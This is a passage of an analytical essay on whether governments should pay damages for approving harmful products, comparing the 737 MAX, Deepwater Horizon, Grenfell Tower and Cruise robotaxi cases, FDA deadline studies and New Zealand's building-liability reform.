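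In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held Finland responsible because a public hospital had not kept a nurse's medical records safe from her colleagues. In countries that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, people whose personal data an AI agent had accessed could bring a similar complaint against the government that stored it. Australians do not have this option because their country is not a member. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra, the kind of evidence such a complaint would need.

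## What past permitting failures show

Courts often decide lawsuits over permits on questions of immunity or duty, without examining why officials granted the permit. Official inquiries can go further because they collect internal documents and question staff without having to decide who owes damages. Long inquiries followed two crashes of a new airliner, an oil-well blowout and a fire in a London tower block. Driverless taxis in San Francisco caused much less harm and led to no public inquiry, but regulators left enough of a record for a comparison.

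### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

Both aircraft had new software called MCAS. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. On both flights the sensor gave false readings and MCAS kept pushing the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots lost control.

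The FAA delegates much of the work of checking a new aircraft to authorised representatives, who are employees of the manufacturer but act on the agency's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what these representatives knew and did not pass on. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

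In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed with the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness anyway.

The FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the flight manual without fully understanding the system. In March 2016, Boeing managers gave MCAS more power at low speeds, and hours later the company asked the FAA to remove it from the manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

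The FAA knew of the risk when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. In late 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had issued a directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault, but the directive did not name MCAS, and the aircraft stayed in service while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about three months after the estimate. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

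Much of the pressure came from Boeing's race against Airbus, whose A320neo threatened its sales. Managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft staff survey from 2020, 49 per cent of the FAA employees who replied believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much to industry.

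Committee staff called this regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it regulated. Only the majority party's staff wrote the report, so its characterizations warrant some caution, but its details come largely from Boeing's emails and interviews with those involved.

According to the report, the representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent, and both Boeing and the agency suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee concluded that the regulations were inadequate. But in a damages claim, compliance would help the government, because *Varig* protects the FAA's choice about how far to trust a manufacturer.

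In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened supervision of the representatives and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. The FAA kept its powers. It took over the final check of each new MAX in 2019 and began handing part of that job back to Boeing in September 2025. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families, to settle a criminal case.

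### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig was finishing an exploratory well, Macondo, for BP. More than four million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, had approved BP's drilling. American law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of what they permit, but an agency can use a categorical exclusion to skip the study for a type of activity that normally does little harm. MMS used one for BP's exploration plan and for each permit to drill.

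The waiver of environmental review that critics often describe applied to the Macondo well but not to the region. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had considered environmental effects four times. It wrote two full impact statements and a shorter assessment covering larger areas of the sea, then excluded the well itself from further review. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), staff who reviewed the exploration plan did not study a spill at that site because the broader documents had covered spills. Those documents had concluded that oil from a deep-water spill would have a minimal effect because it would degrade before reaching shore.

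BP had estimated that a worst-case spill could reach 162,000 barrels a day, and its response plan assumed the company could handle 300,000. An MMS office compared the two figures, but neither appeared in the agency's environmental documents.

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) knew about the danger of a deepwater blowout a decade before the Macondo disaster. In 2000 its staff calculated an average of seven blowouts for every 1,000 wells started, and estimated that stopping one in deep water could take up to 120 days. They recommended more research. In its final decision, the agency called an underwater release "a very low-probability event" and concluded that none of the missing research justified delaying decisions. The Macondo well flowed for almost three months, within the staff's estimate.

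The law gave the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) at most 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. MMS approved one of BP's four drilling permits in nine days, another in four, and the other two on the day BP applied. The last approval came on 15 April 2010, five days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The speed is less troubling than it looks, because both same-day permits covered changes to a well that MMS had already approved.

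A fuller environmental study would probably not have prevented the blowout. *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011), by the commission's co-chairs, traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. The cement at the bottom of the well was defective, and workers misread the test that should have revealed it. No environmental reviewer would have seen either problem in advance, though a better study might have forced BP to prepare properly for a spill. Federal regulations did not specify how to carry out the test or what counted as passing it, and a rule that did might have stopped the explosion.

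The absence of such rules had a lot to do with the agency's other jobs. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up in May 2010, found that MMS leased the seabed, collected the revenue, issued the permits and enforced the safety rules. A 1978 law required it to promote "expeditious and orderly development" while protecting people and the environment. The commission concluded that demand for revenue and pressure from industry often pushed the agency to put development first. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's finding that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

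For years, industry opposition stopped MMS from requiring companies to run a documented safety-management system. The agency adopted the requirement only in September 2010. It also dropped a plan to collect more data on accidents after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost.

*Reform in Real Time*, by the political scientist Carrigan, shows that elected politicians and the public also wanted more drilling, so MMS would have had to defy the people it answered to in order to resist it. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deep-water leases. MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings on regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one in the next 14 years. In March 2010 Gallup found that Americans preferred energy production to environmental protection by seven percentage points, whereas in 2001 they had preferred environmental protection by 16.

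MMS also had a reputation for misconduct, but the commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses played any part in the blowout, according to a passage quoted by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. The scandal that investigators had uncovered involved revenue staff in the royalty programme, who took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

The Interior Department dissolved MMS within weeks of the explosion. By 2011 it had put leasing and safety enforcement into separate bureaus and revenue collection into a third office, according to Newsday. Carrigan argues that the change was largely symbolic, because the staff kept working together much as before. Congressional attention also faded, from 14 hearings with the agency's staff in 2010 to five in 2012.

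The separation of leasing from safety lasted about 15 years. On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order merging the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* gives better coordination and less duplication as reasons for the merger. Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's audit office to investigate whether the department was removing the "firewall" between development and safety (Rep. Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

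If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, reversing it may also change little. Staffing could matter more. The two bureaus once had 1,500 full-time employees and now have about 1,000, and the administration has proposed 874, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. The new agency will also have to supervise seabed mining, which the United States has not had before.

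The federal government paid no damages for approving BP's well and was one of the governments that shared a settlement of about $20 billion from the company.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, spread to the outside wall and climbed the building. It killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

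No ministry had approved the panels on Grenfell Tower the way the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. English law required outside walls to resist the spread of fire, but the housing department's guidance on how to comply let builders rely on a rating for the panel's surface, which was a poor guide to how its core would burn. The local council, Kensington and Chelsea, which owned the tower, then checked the refurbishment and certified it as complete.

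The government had plenty of warning:

- Fires spread up the cladding of tower blocks near Liverpool in 1991 and in Scotland in 1999, and a parliamentary committee then called for stricter requirements.
- In a test commissioned by the government in 2001, panels with the same kind of core burned violently. The department neither published the result nor tightened its guidance.
- In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, killed six people. In 2013 the coroner asked the department to make its guidance clearer, and it had not finished doing so when Grenfell burned.

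Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, led the public inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024. The report called the department "poorly run", "complacent" and "defensive", and concluded that officials had been well aware of the cladding risk by 2016, according to Inside Housing. The government of the time wanted to cut regulation, and departments had to remove old rules before they could add new ones. The inquiry found that this push for deregulation dominated the department's thinking so much that officials ignored or delayed matters of life and death. It rejected testimony from Lord Pickles, a former housing secretary, that the policy had not covered building regulations.

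The inquiry also found that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed how dangerous they were, and that two insulation makers had misrepresented their fire tests. The council's inspector was overworked and poorly trained. The inquiry criticised the wider system, in which councils and private inspectors competed for building-control work and tended to treat builders as customers.

In the Grenfell case, the department took too long to change a rule it had good reason to distrust. Nobody was rushing an approval, so the case is more like Minamata than Deepwater Horizon.

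The department still exists under a new name. Parliament created a regulator for high-rise buildings in 2022, and in February 2025 the government accepted the inquiry's findings and promised a single regulator for construction. About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and neighbours settled their civil claims in 2023, reportedly for around £150 million in total. The defendants included public bodies, but because the claims were settled, no court decided whether those bodies had owed the victims a duty.

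### Cruise in San Francisco

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo run driverless taxis around the clock in San Francisco. The fire department had told the commission that driverless cars had got in the way of its crews more than 50 times that year. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners in favour, had worked as a lawyer for Cruise. He acknowledged that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers did not exist yet, but he believed the technology could make roads safer.

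A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the request of the Department of Motor Vehicles. On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of not disclosing in its first account that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

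It is unclear how far the August vote contributed to the injury. The Department of Motor Vehicles decided whether Cruise's cars could drive themselves, while the commission decided only whether they could carry paying passengers. The vote made more trips likely, but Cruise already had permission to run cars without drivers. Splitting responsibility between two agencies made it easier for each to leave safety to the other.

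Cruise paid $112,500 to the commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The commission faced no comparable consequence, and in March 2024 it let Waymo expand to Los Angeles.

California acted earlier with Waymo, stopping the failing part of its service before waiting for an injury. On 11 November 2026 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, Fortune reported that month. The company then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets.

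### What recurs

| | Regulator also promoted or owned the project | Company did some of the checking | Officials had a warning | Company hid or withheld facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Not formally | Yes, Boeing staff acted for the FAA | Yes, at the latest after the first crash | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes, MMS leased the seabed and collected revenue | Partly, BP wrote the spill plan | Yes, in 2000 | Not a main finding |
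| Grenfell Tower | Yes, the council owned the tower | Partly, makers supplied test results | Yes, from the 1990s | Yes |
| Cruise | No | Partly, Cruise reported its own incidents | Yes, from the fire department | Yes, after the crash |

In all four cases officials had a warning that had too little effect, usually because nobody had to act on it. The coroner could ask the housing department to change its guidance but could not order it to, and MMS staff could recommend research but could not delay a lease. The FAA's crash estimate did not automatically ground the aircraft. A duty to reply is not enough on its own. The housing secretary answered the coroner in writing, as required, but four years later the department had still not finished revising its guidance. Officials would have found it harder to neglect a warning if they had been required to act on it by a fixed date or publish their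 reasons for not acting. A court or legislature could also have examined those reasons.

Delegation is harder to criticise, because a regulator often has no choice. Manufacturers understand their products better than officials do, and they pay better. The commission on Deepwater Horizon complained that the Minerals Management Service lacked technical expertise, which is a reason both to hire more staff and to use the industry's knowledge. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and flying has become far safer over that time. The danger in the 737 MAX case came from how the delegation worked. The representatives who did the FAA's work at Boeing depended on the company for their careers and had no firm duty to report their concerns. The White House accord on frontier AI raises the same question about how delegation is arranged, because it relies on developers to monitor their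 own models and to let outside auditors in.

Reformers most often propose separating the promotion of an industry from its regulation. An agency with a dual mandate, to help an industry grow and to keep it safe, has a conflict of interest because stopping a project hurts its results on growth. The people who want growth are also usually better organised than those at risk. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because of this conflict, and Japan took nuclear safety regulation away from its industry ministry after Fukushima.

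The evidence that separating safety regulation from industry promotion works is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Congress cut back the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a crash in Florida, yet FAA managers were still siding with Boeing two decades later. Carrigan found little practical change after the break-up of MMS. Before the Grenfell fire, ministers pressed against new rules, and they could have put the same pressure on an independent agency. Separation probably helps most when the regulator also has its own budget and a leader whom politicians cannot easily remove. The commission on Deepwater Horizon recommended that the head of a new safety authority serve a fixed term spanning more than one presidency, but the 2010 reorganisation of MMS did not include such a term.

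This conflict of interest already exists in AI, because the Commerce Department tests frontier models and is part of an administration that wants American developers to win.

Other features vary between cases. Officials hurried at Macondo but were very slow over Grenfell. Corruption explains little, since the only proven misconduct, at MMS, had nothing to do with the Macondo well. Company deception mattered a great deal in the MAX and Grenfell cases, and after the San Francisco crash.

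Officials also broke few definite rules. The categorical exclusion was an established procedure, the FAA insisted it had followed its regulations, and the commission in California could vote either way. The council's decision to certify the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower came closest to a clear breach. Under *Berkovitz*, an American court would therefore have barred most claims based on the failures these inquiries found most serious.

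All of these comparisons rely on disasters that people chose to study because they ended badly. Investigators who know the outcome can find warnings in almost any large organisation's files, and nobody holds an inquiry into an aircraft that officials certified in the same way but that never crashed. The four cases show how a permit can go wrong, but not how often delegation or a dual mandate leads to harm, which would require also counting the approvals that turned out well.

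### Whether faster approval does harm

The best data come from medicines, because the FDA, the US drug regulator, approves many drugs and records what happens to them. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency has committed to decide most applications by a deadline, typically ten months for an ordinary drug.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the weeks just before review deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

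| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high for drugs approved near a deadline. If two in every 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, about ten in every 100 approved near a deadline would be. The intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare. For withdrawals, the data are consistent with anything from a slightly higher risk to a far higher one.

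FDA staff challenged the study in a letter to the journal, arguing that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. The researchers acknowledged errors and published a corrected analysis, but maintained that drugs approved near the deadline had more safety problems. The figures above come from the original version, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, published by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012, found the same pattern in a richer set of data and suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

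Another possible explanation is that officials approve the easy drugs early and argue over the difficult ones until time runs out. Drugs approved near a deadline would then be riskier, but not because of the deadline. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot fully rule out this alternative.

The finding concerns deadlines rather than speed, since a quick review of a simple product may be safe and a slow review can still end in a rushed decision. The 30-day limit at MMS was such a deadline. The federal scheme for frontier AI has a looser limit, because it caps the government's early access at 30 days but doesn't require anyone to approve the model. If officials came to treat the end of that period as the deadline for clearing a model, the drug studies would be a reason to worry.

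Evidence about AI products is more recent and harder to interpret. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for all devices authorised by the usual route. On that route, a company normally has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. Recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation.

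This supports the view that the agency let some devices through with too little testing, but the high share of early recalls is weaker evidence than it looks. Most AI devices are new, and a device authorised in 2023 had not been on sale long enough by 2024 to have a late recall. Early recalls would therefore make up a larger share of the total even if AI devices were no worse than others. Recalls also vary widely in seriousness, and some amount to a software update. Of the 950 devices, 890 had no recall.

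The study did not compare devices the FDA reviewed quickly with ones it reviewed slowly, so it cannot show that speed caused the recalls. It also did not count the patients who benefited from getting a device sooner.

Delaying approval can also harm people, and few studies count both the harm from delay and the harm from hasty approval. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2005) tried to count both for the drug deadlines. It estimated that faster access to medicines had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had lost about 56,000 years as an extreme upper limit. On those figures, the faster system was clearly worth having, even if some of its approvals were mistakes. But the paper counted harm only from withdrawn drugs, and a drug can injure many people while staying on the market with a stronger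 warning.

Driverless cars raise the same problem. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds as the service grows, a regulator that keeps the cars off the road for an extra year will allow some injuries that they would have prevented. The people injured won't know that the regulator's decision played a part, so they won't sue or ask for an inquiry, whereas the woman dragged by the Cruise car could be identified at once. Officials who expect blame only for the harm they allow therefore have a reason to be too cautious, just as officials who are held responsible for an industry's growth have a reason to be too lax.

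## The arguments for and against making governments pay

Whether governments should pay depends on what damages are for, while court rulings under existing law often depend on one regulation or clause. Cass (1987), in *The Discretionary Function Exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act*, written for a US government advisory body, starts from two widely accepted purposes of tort law: compensating injured people and influencing those who can cause injuries. Damages paid by a government may serve only one of these purposes.

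### Risk, fairness and deterrence

The simplest argument for making governments pay is about responsibility for risk:

1. People who expose others to a danger should bear the cost if it does harm.
2. A government that authorises a dangerous product exposes people to it.
3. Therefore the government should bear at least part of the cost.

Critics doubt that authorising a product amounts to exposing people to it, since a licence only lifts a ban that the state itself imposed. In a country with no medicines regulator, few people would blame the state for each bad drug, and it seems odd that a state should owe more because it tried to protect people. But licensing also changes how other people behave. Patients stop investigating medicines for themselves, and hospitals treat approval as evidence of safety. The argument for making a government pay is stronger when it promoted the product, because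 it did much more than lift a ban.

A different argument starts from who gains:

1. Allowing a risky technology benefits the public as a whole.
2. It also injures a few people who did nothing to deserve it.
3. People who share the benefits of a policy should share its losses.
4. Taxes are the practical way to share them, so the government should pay.

Justice Kanno reasoned this way about nuclear power after Fukushima. Cass provides some economic support, arguing that the US federal government can almost always spread a loss more widely than any other party.

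Cass also recognises that if the aim is to spread losses, it doesn't matter whether the government had anything to do with the injury. Someone paralysed by ordinary polio needs money as much as Mary Jane Griffin did, so the argument seems to support public insurance for everyone. A defender can answer that Griffin, unlike the other patient, was hurt by a programme that protected other people. That is a good answer for vaccines, but a weaker one for a product whose profits went mostly to the company's shareholders, who ought to pay first.

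The third argument is about behaviour:

1. Officials take too little care when strangers bear the cost of their mistakes.
2. Making the government pay brings that cost home to officials.
3. Therefore officials will take more care.

Most of the dispute is over whether the cost ever reaches the officials.

### Votes and money

*Making Government Pay* (Levinson, 2000) argues that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. A company that pays damages makes less profit, and its owners may replace the managers. A government agency has no owners and answers to politicians, who want votes. Politicians lose few votes over a payment spread across millions of taxpayers, and may even benefit from it, because a victim who has received money has less reason to campaign.

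American figures fit this view. Payments under the Federal Tort Claims Act in 2022 came to less than 0.01 per cent of federal spending. Individual officials pay even less. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found that police officers in 44 large jurisdictions personally paid 0.02 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases between 2006 and 2011.

The usual reply is that damages deter politicians by using up money they would like to spend on things that win votes. This is much more convincing for a small public body, such as a local council, than for the US federal agencies that review AI models. In 2022 the media reported that Queenstown Lakes, a district council in New Zealand, faced a bill of NZ$162.9 million over a single defective property. Covering it would have meant a 9.6 per cent rise in local property taxes, or about NZ$305 a year per property for 30 years. Voters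 notice a bill like that but wouldn't notice one of the same size in the US federal budget.

Opponents of liability also use the fact that taxpayers pay to argue that damages are unfair:

1. Damages against a government come from taxpayers.
2. The taxpayers did not make the bad decision.
3. It is unfair to charge people for a mistake they did not make.

When a government pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers who did not make the mistake. If it doesn't pay, the victim, who did not make it either, bears the loss. Dividing a $2 million loss among ten million taxpayers costs each of them 20 cents.

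### Judges and the price of safety

Congress kept part of the government's immunity in 1946 partly to stop courts from second-guessing policy. The argument behind that choice runs as follows:

1. How much safety to buy, and what to give up for it, is a choice for elected politicians and the agencies they supervise.
2. To find an agency negligent, a judge must decide that it should have bought more safety.
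3. Therefore damages suits let judges make choices that belong to other people.

Cass illustrates the second step with a private security firm whose guard fires a gun carelessly. A court that holds the firm liable implicitly decides that the firm should have spent more on choosing, training or supervising guards, or done less guarding. A similar verdict about a naval gunner would raise questions about how the country divides its defence budget.

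Cass adds that judges in damages cases may overestimate how likely an accident looked beforehand, because they know it happened. They may also be more willing to find fault when an injured person is asking for compensation.

These worries apply to some suits much more than others. A judge does not have to choose a level of safety if a regulation has already set one, as the monkey test did in Griffin's case. Cass concedes that the argument, taken to its limit, would protect the government even when an employee crashes a car, because budgets also determine how well drivers are trained. Hindsight and sympathy can distort suits against companies too, but people don't generally conclude that companies should be immune. The argument is much stronger against a claim that an agency should have hired more inspectors than against a claim that an inspector misread a result.

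### Ten approvals

The over-caution argument concerns what officials do before any accident:

1. An agency that approves a harmful product may have to pay the people it injures.
2. An agency that refuses a good product pays nobody.
3. Officials respond to this difference.
4. Therefore liability makes them refuse or delay too many products.

Suppose an agency approves ten products. Nine bring benefits worth $100 million each, and the tenth causes $600 million of harm. Nobody could have known which one would cause harm, so each appeared to have a 90 per cent chance of gaining $100 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $600 million, an average gain of $30 million. The agency was right to approve all ten, and the public is $300 million better off.

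Suppose the law makes the agency pay for all the harm, even when the agency wasn't careless, and gives it no credit for the benefits. The agency then expects to lose an average of $60 million on each approval, so it refuses all ten and the public loses its $300 million.

An agency can just as easily make the opposite mistake and approve too much. If it never pays for harm and politicians judge it by how fast the industry grows, it would approve ten products even if it expected two to be disastrous, and the public would be $400 million worse off.

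Suppose an agency takes into account a share *b* of a product's benefits and a share *h* of its harm, and approves the product when *b* times the expected benefit is greater than *h* times the expected harm. Its decisions are correct whenever *b* and *h* are equal, even if both are small. Liability raises *h*, which improves decisions if officials were ignoring harm to please an industry and worsens them if they already feared blame more than they valued progress. An agency inside an administration that wants its own AI developers to win probably starts with a low *h*, so some liability might improve its decisions.

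Negligence law is also less harsh than the rule in the example. If nobody could have identified the bad product, the agency was not careless and owes nothing. If a $10 million test on each product would have found it, the agency could have prevented $600 million of harm by spending $100 million on tests, and skipping them was probably negligent. The agency can avoid liability by testing, without refusing anything. Officials may still refuse too much if they expect judges to mistake bad luck for carelessness.

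Under negligence law, if one product in ten harms people although nobody was careless, its victims get nothing, even when the other nine produced more than enough value to compensate them. No-fault schemes are meant to compensate such victims.

Opponents of liability cannot easily combine the over-caution argument with Levinson's. If officials are not influenced by damages because taxpayers pay the damages, they should not be frightened into refusing good products either. The two arguments are compatible only if officials fear something else about a lawsuit, such as the publicity or having to testify.

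### When the company has disappeared

The last argument against liability is that the state ends up paying for other people's wrongs:

1. The company that made a harmful product is usually more to blame than the agency that approved it.
2. Companies can close or go bankrupt, but the state remains.
3. If victims can collect everything from the state, they will pursue the state, and companies will have less reason to stay able to pay.
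4. Therefore state liability moves the cost from the company to the public and makes companies more careless.

The third step depends on how the law divides a loss among several wrongdoers. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole loss from any party whose wrong caused it. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them, if they can pay. Under *proportionate liability*, each party owes only its own share.

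Suppose a house needs NZ$500,000 of repairs. A court decides that the builder is 80 per cent responsible and the council that approved the work 20 per cent.

| Situation | Builder pays | Council pays | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, under either rule | NZ$400,000 | NZ$100,000 | Nothing |
| Builder is bankrupt, joint and several liability | Nothing | NZ$500,000 | Nothing |
| Builder is bankrupt, proportionate liability | Nothing | NZ$100,000 | NZ$400,000 |

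The bankrupt builder pays nothing under either rule, so joint and several liability doesn't directly reduce what the builder pays. The choice of rule decides only whether the council or the owner covers the builder's share. It can affect builders only indirectly, if owners who know they carry the risk choose their builders more carefully.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand is a good place to test these arguments because its courts make councils pay for carelessly approving buildings. An appeal court held in 1979 that a council owed a duty of care to a later buyer of a house, and the Supreme Court extended the duty to commercial buildings in 2012, as the law firm Hesketh Henry explains. Councils are jointly and severally liable with builders, developers and designers.

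In the late 1990s and 2000s, builders in New Zealand put up large numbers of leaky homes. A 2009 estimate put the total at 42,000 buildings and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. Councils had owed buyers a duty of care for about two decades by then, but the prospect of paying had not made them careful enough to prevent the problem. Claims over hidden damp take years to appear, so they may have come too late to warn councils. Some people in the industry told officials that councils had been too lax and became stricter after the crisis.

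Davies and Tran (2018), in *Liability outcomes in the building sector*, examined 138 court and tribunal decisions from 2008 to 2018 on who should pay for building defects. Councils' own shares came to about NZ$29 million, but they may have had to pay NZ$78 million because other parties could not pay. In up to 30 of the 62 cases where a council could have to cover other parties' shares, it may have paid for everything.

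Few disputes reach a ruling, so Davies and Tran scaled their results up to an estimated 8,800 disputes. On that basis, councils paid about NZ$332 million extra over the period, and owners were still about NZ$458 million short. These figures are upper limits that depend heavily on assumptions, including a guess that only one dispute in 20 ends in a ruling.

A council can end up paying far more than its share of the blame. In a 2015 case over the Nautilus, an apartment block in Auckland, the court held the council 20 per cent responsible, but the council paid about 95 per cent of the NZ$24 million award.

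New Zealand's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered joint and several liability twice and wanted to keep it both times. Its 2014 report, *Liability of Multiple Defendants*, called it "clearly the preferable system". The commission reasoned that when one responsible party has vanished, a council that helped cause the loss should cover the missing share before an innocent owner does. It also wanted to cap what councils pay. Officials later worked on a cap of 20 per cent, which would protect a council even when it was entirely to blame. In a case over a hospital in Masterton, a court found the council 100 per cent negligent, and a 20 per cent cap would have left the hospital's owner with a fifth of its damages.

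### What the councils did

Supporters of a new rule say that liability makes councils obstructive. David Seymour, the deputy prime minister, said that a council liable for a whole project becomes "increasingly stressed", especially about innovative building materials (RNZ, 2025).

*Risk, liability and insurance in the building sector*, a 2022 position statement from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, reported no concrete evidence that councils were taking excessive care. Councils took 14 working days on average to process an application, against a legal limit of 20, although about a quarter of them fell far short of meeting it. In 2020 the World Bank ranked New Zealand seventh for ease of getting a construction permit, ahead of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, where liability rules were more favourable to regulators.

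Neither figure is strong evidence. Those countries differ in many ways besides liability, and the World Bank abandoned the ranking in 2021 over irregularities in its data. The 14-day figure excludes the time a council spends waiting for an applicant to answer its questions. A council worried about liability would probably ask more questions, and the ministry had no reliable count of them.

Three years later the ministry changed its mind. MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) attributed councils' risk aversion and slow consents to the liability rule, and recommended proportionate liability. The ministry had no new measurements of councils' behaviour and could not quantify the costs or benefits of the change. A panel of officials reviewed the document and found that it only partially met the quality criteria. The ministry also rated its certainty about the gains for homeowners as low,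 because some councils would probably stay cautious anyway.

The ministry's better argument was that making councils pay can be unfair to ratepayers. Some developers set up a company for one project and close it afterwards, which leaves the council as the only party that can pay. Councils also have to do this work by law, make no profit from it, and have few ways to insure against the risk.

The ministry also expects owners to check builders more carefully, but some owners can't. As Cass notes, the economist Ronald Coase showed that the victim can sometimes avoid a harm more cheaply than anyone else. That may be true of someone who hires a builder, but it can't be true of someone who buys the house ten years later and cannot see inside the walls.

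More recent figures weaken the claim that fear of liability slows councils down. In the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026), the building minister reported that 62 of the 64 authorities supplying data had met a new target for inspections in the June quarter. They completed 97.8 per cent of about 87,000 inspections within three working days, while the old liability rule still applied. These figures measure delay, not caution, since an inspector can arrive promptly and still be too strict.

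### The change to proportionate liability

The government introduced its reform in June 2026. According to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026), proportionate liability would apply to building work that receives consent a year or more after the bill becomes law. To protect owners, builders would have to provide warranties on most residential projects worth NZ$100,000 or more, covering defects for at least one year and structural defects for ten. Designers would need professional indemnity insurance.

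The government could suspend the warranty and insurance rules for up to two years at a time if cover became scarce or too expensive. Insurers are most likely to withdraw when defects turn out to be widespread, and a critic quoted by RNZ in 2025 said they are generally unwilling to cover leaks. If the rules were suspended, new owners could lose both the council's guarantee and the warranty meant to replace it.

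The New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026) page showed the bill before a select committee in September, with a report due on 29 December. Public submissions closed on 15 November, according to Carters' *The Building Amendment Bill needs you!* (2026). The lawyers Murison and Nikolic thought the change might have cross-party support.

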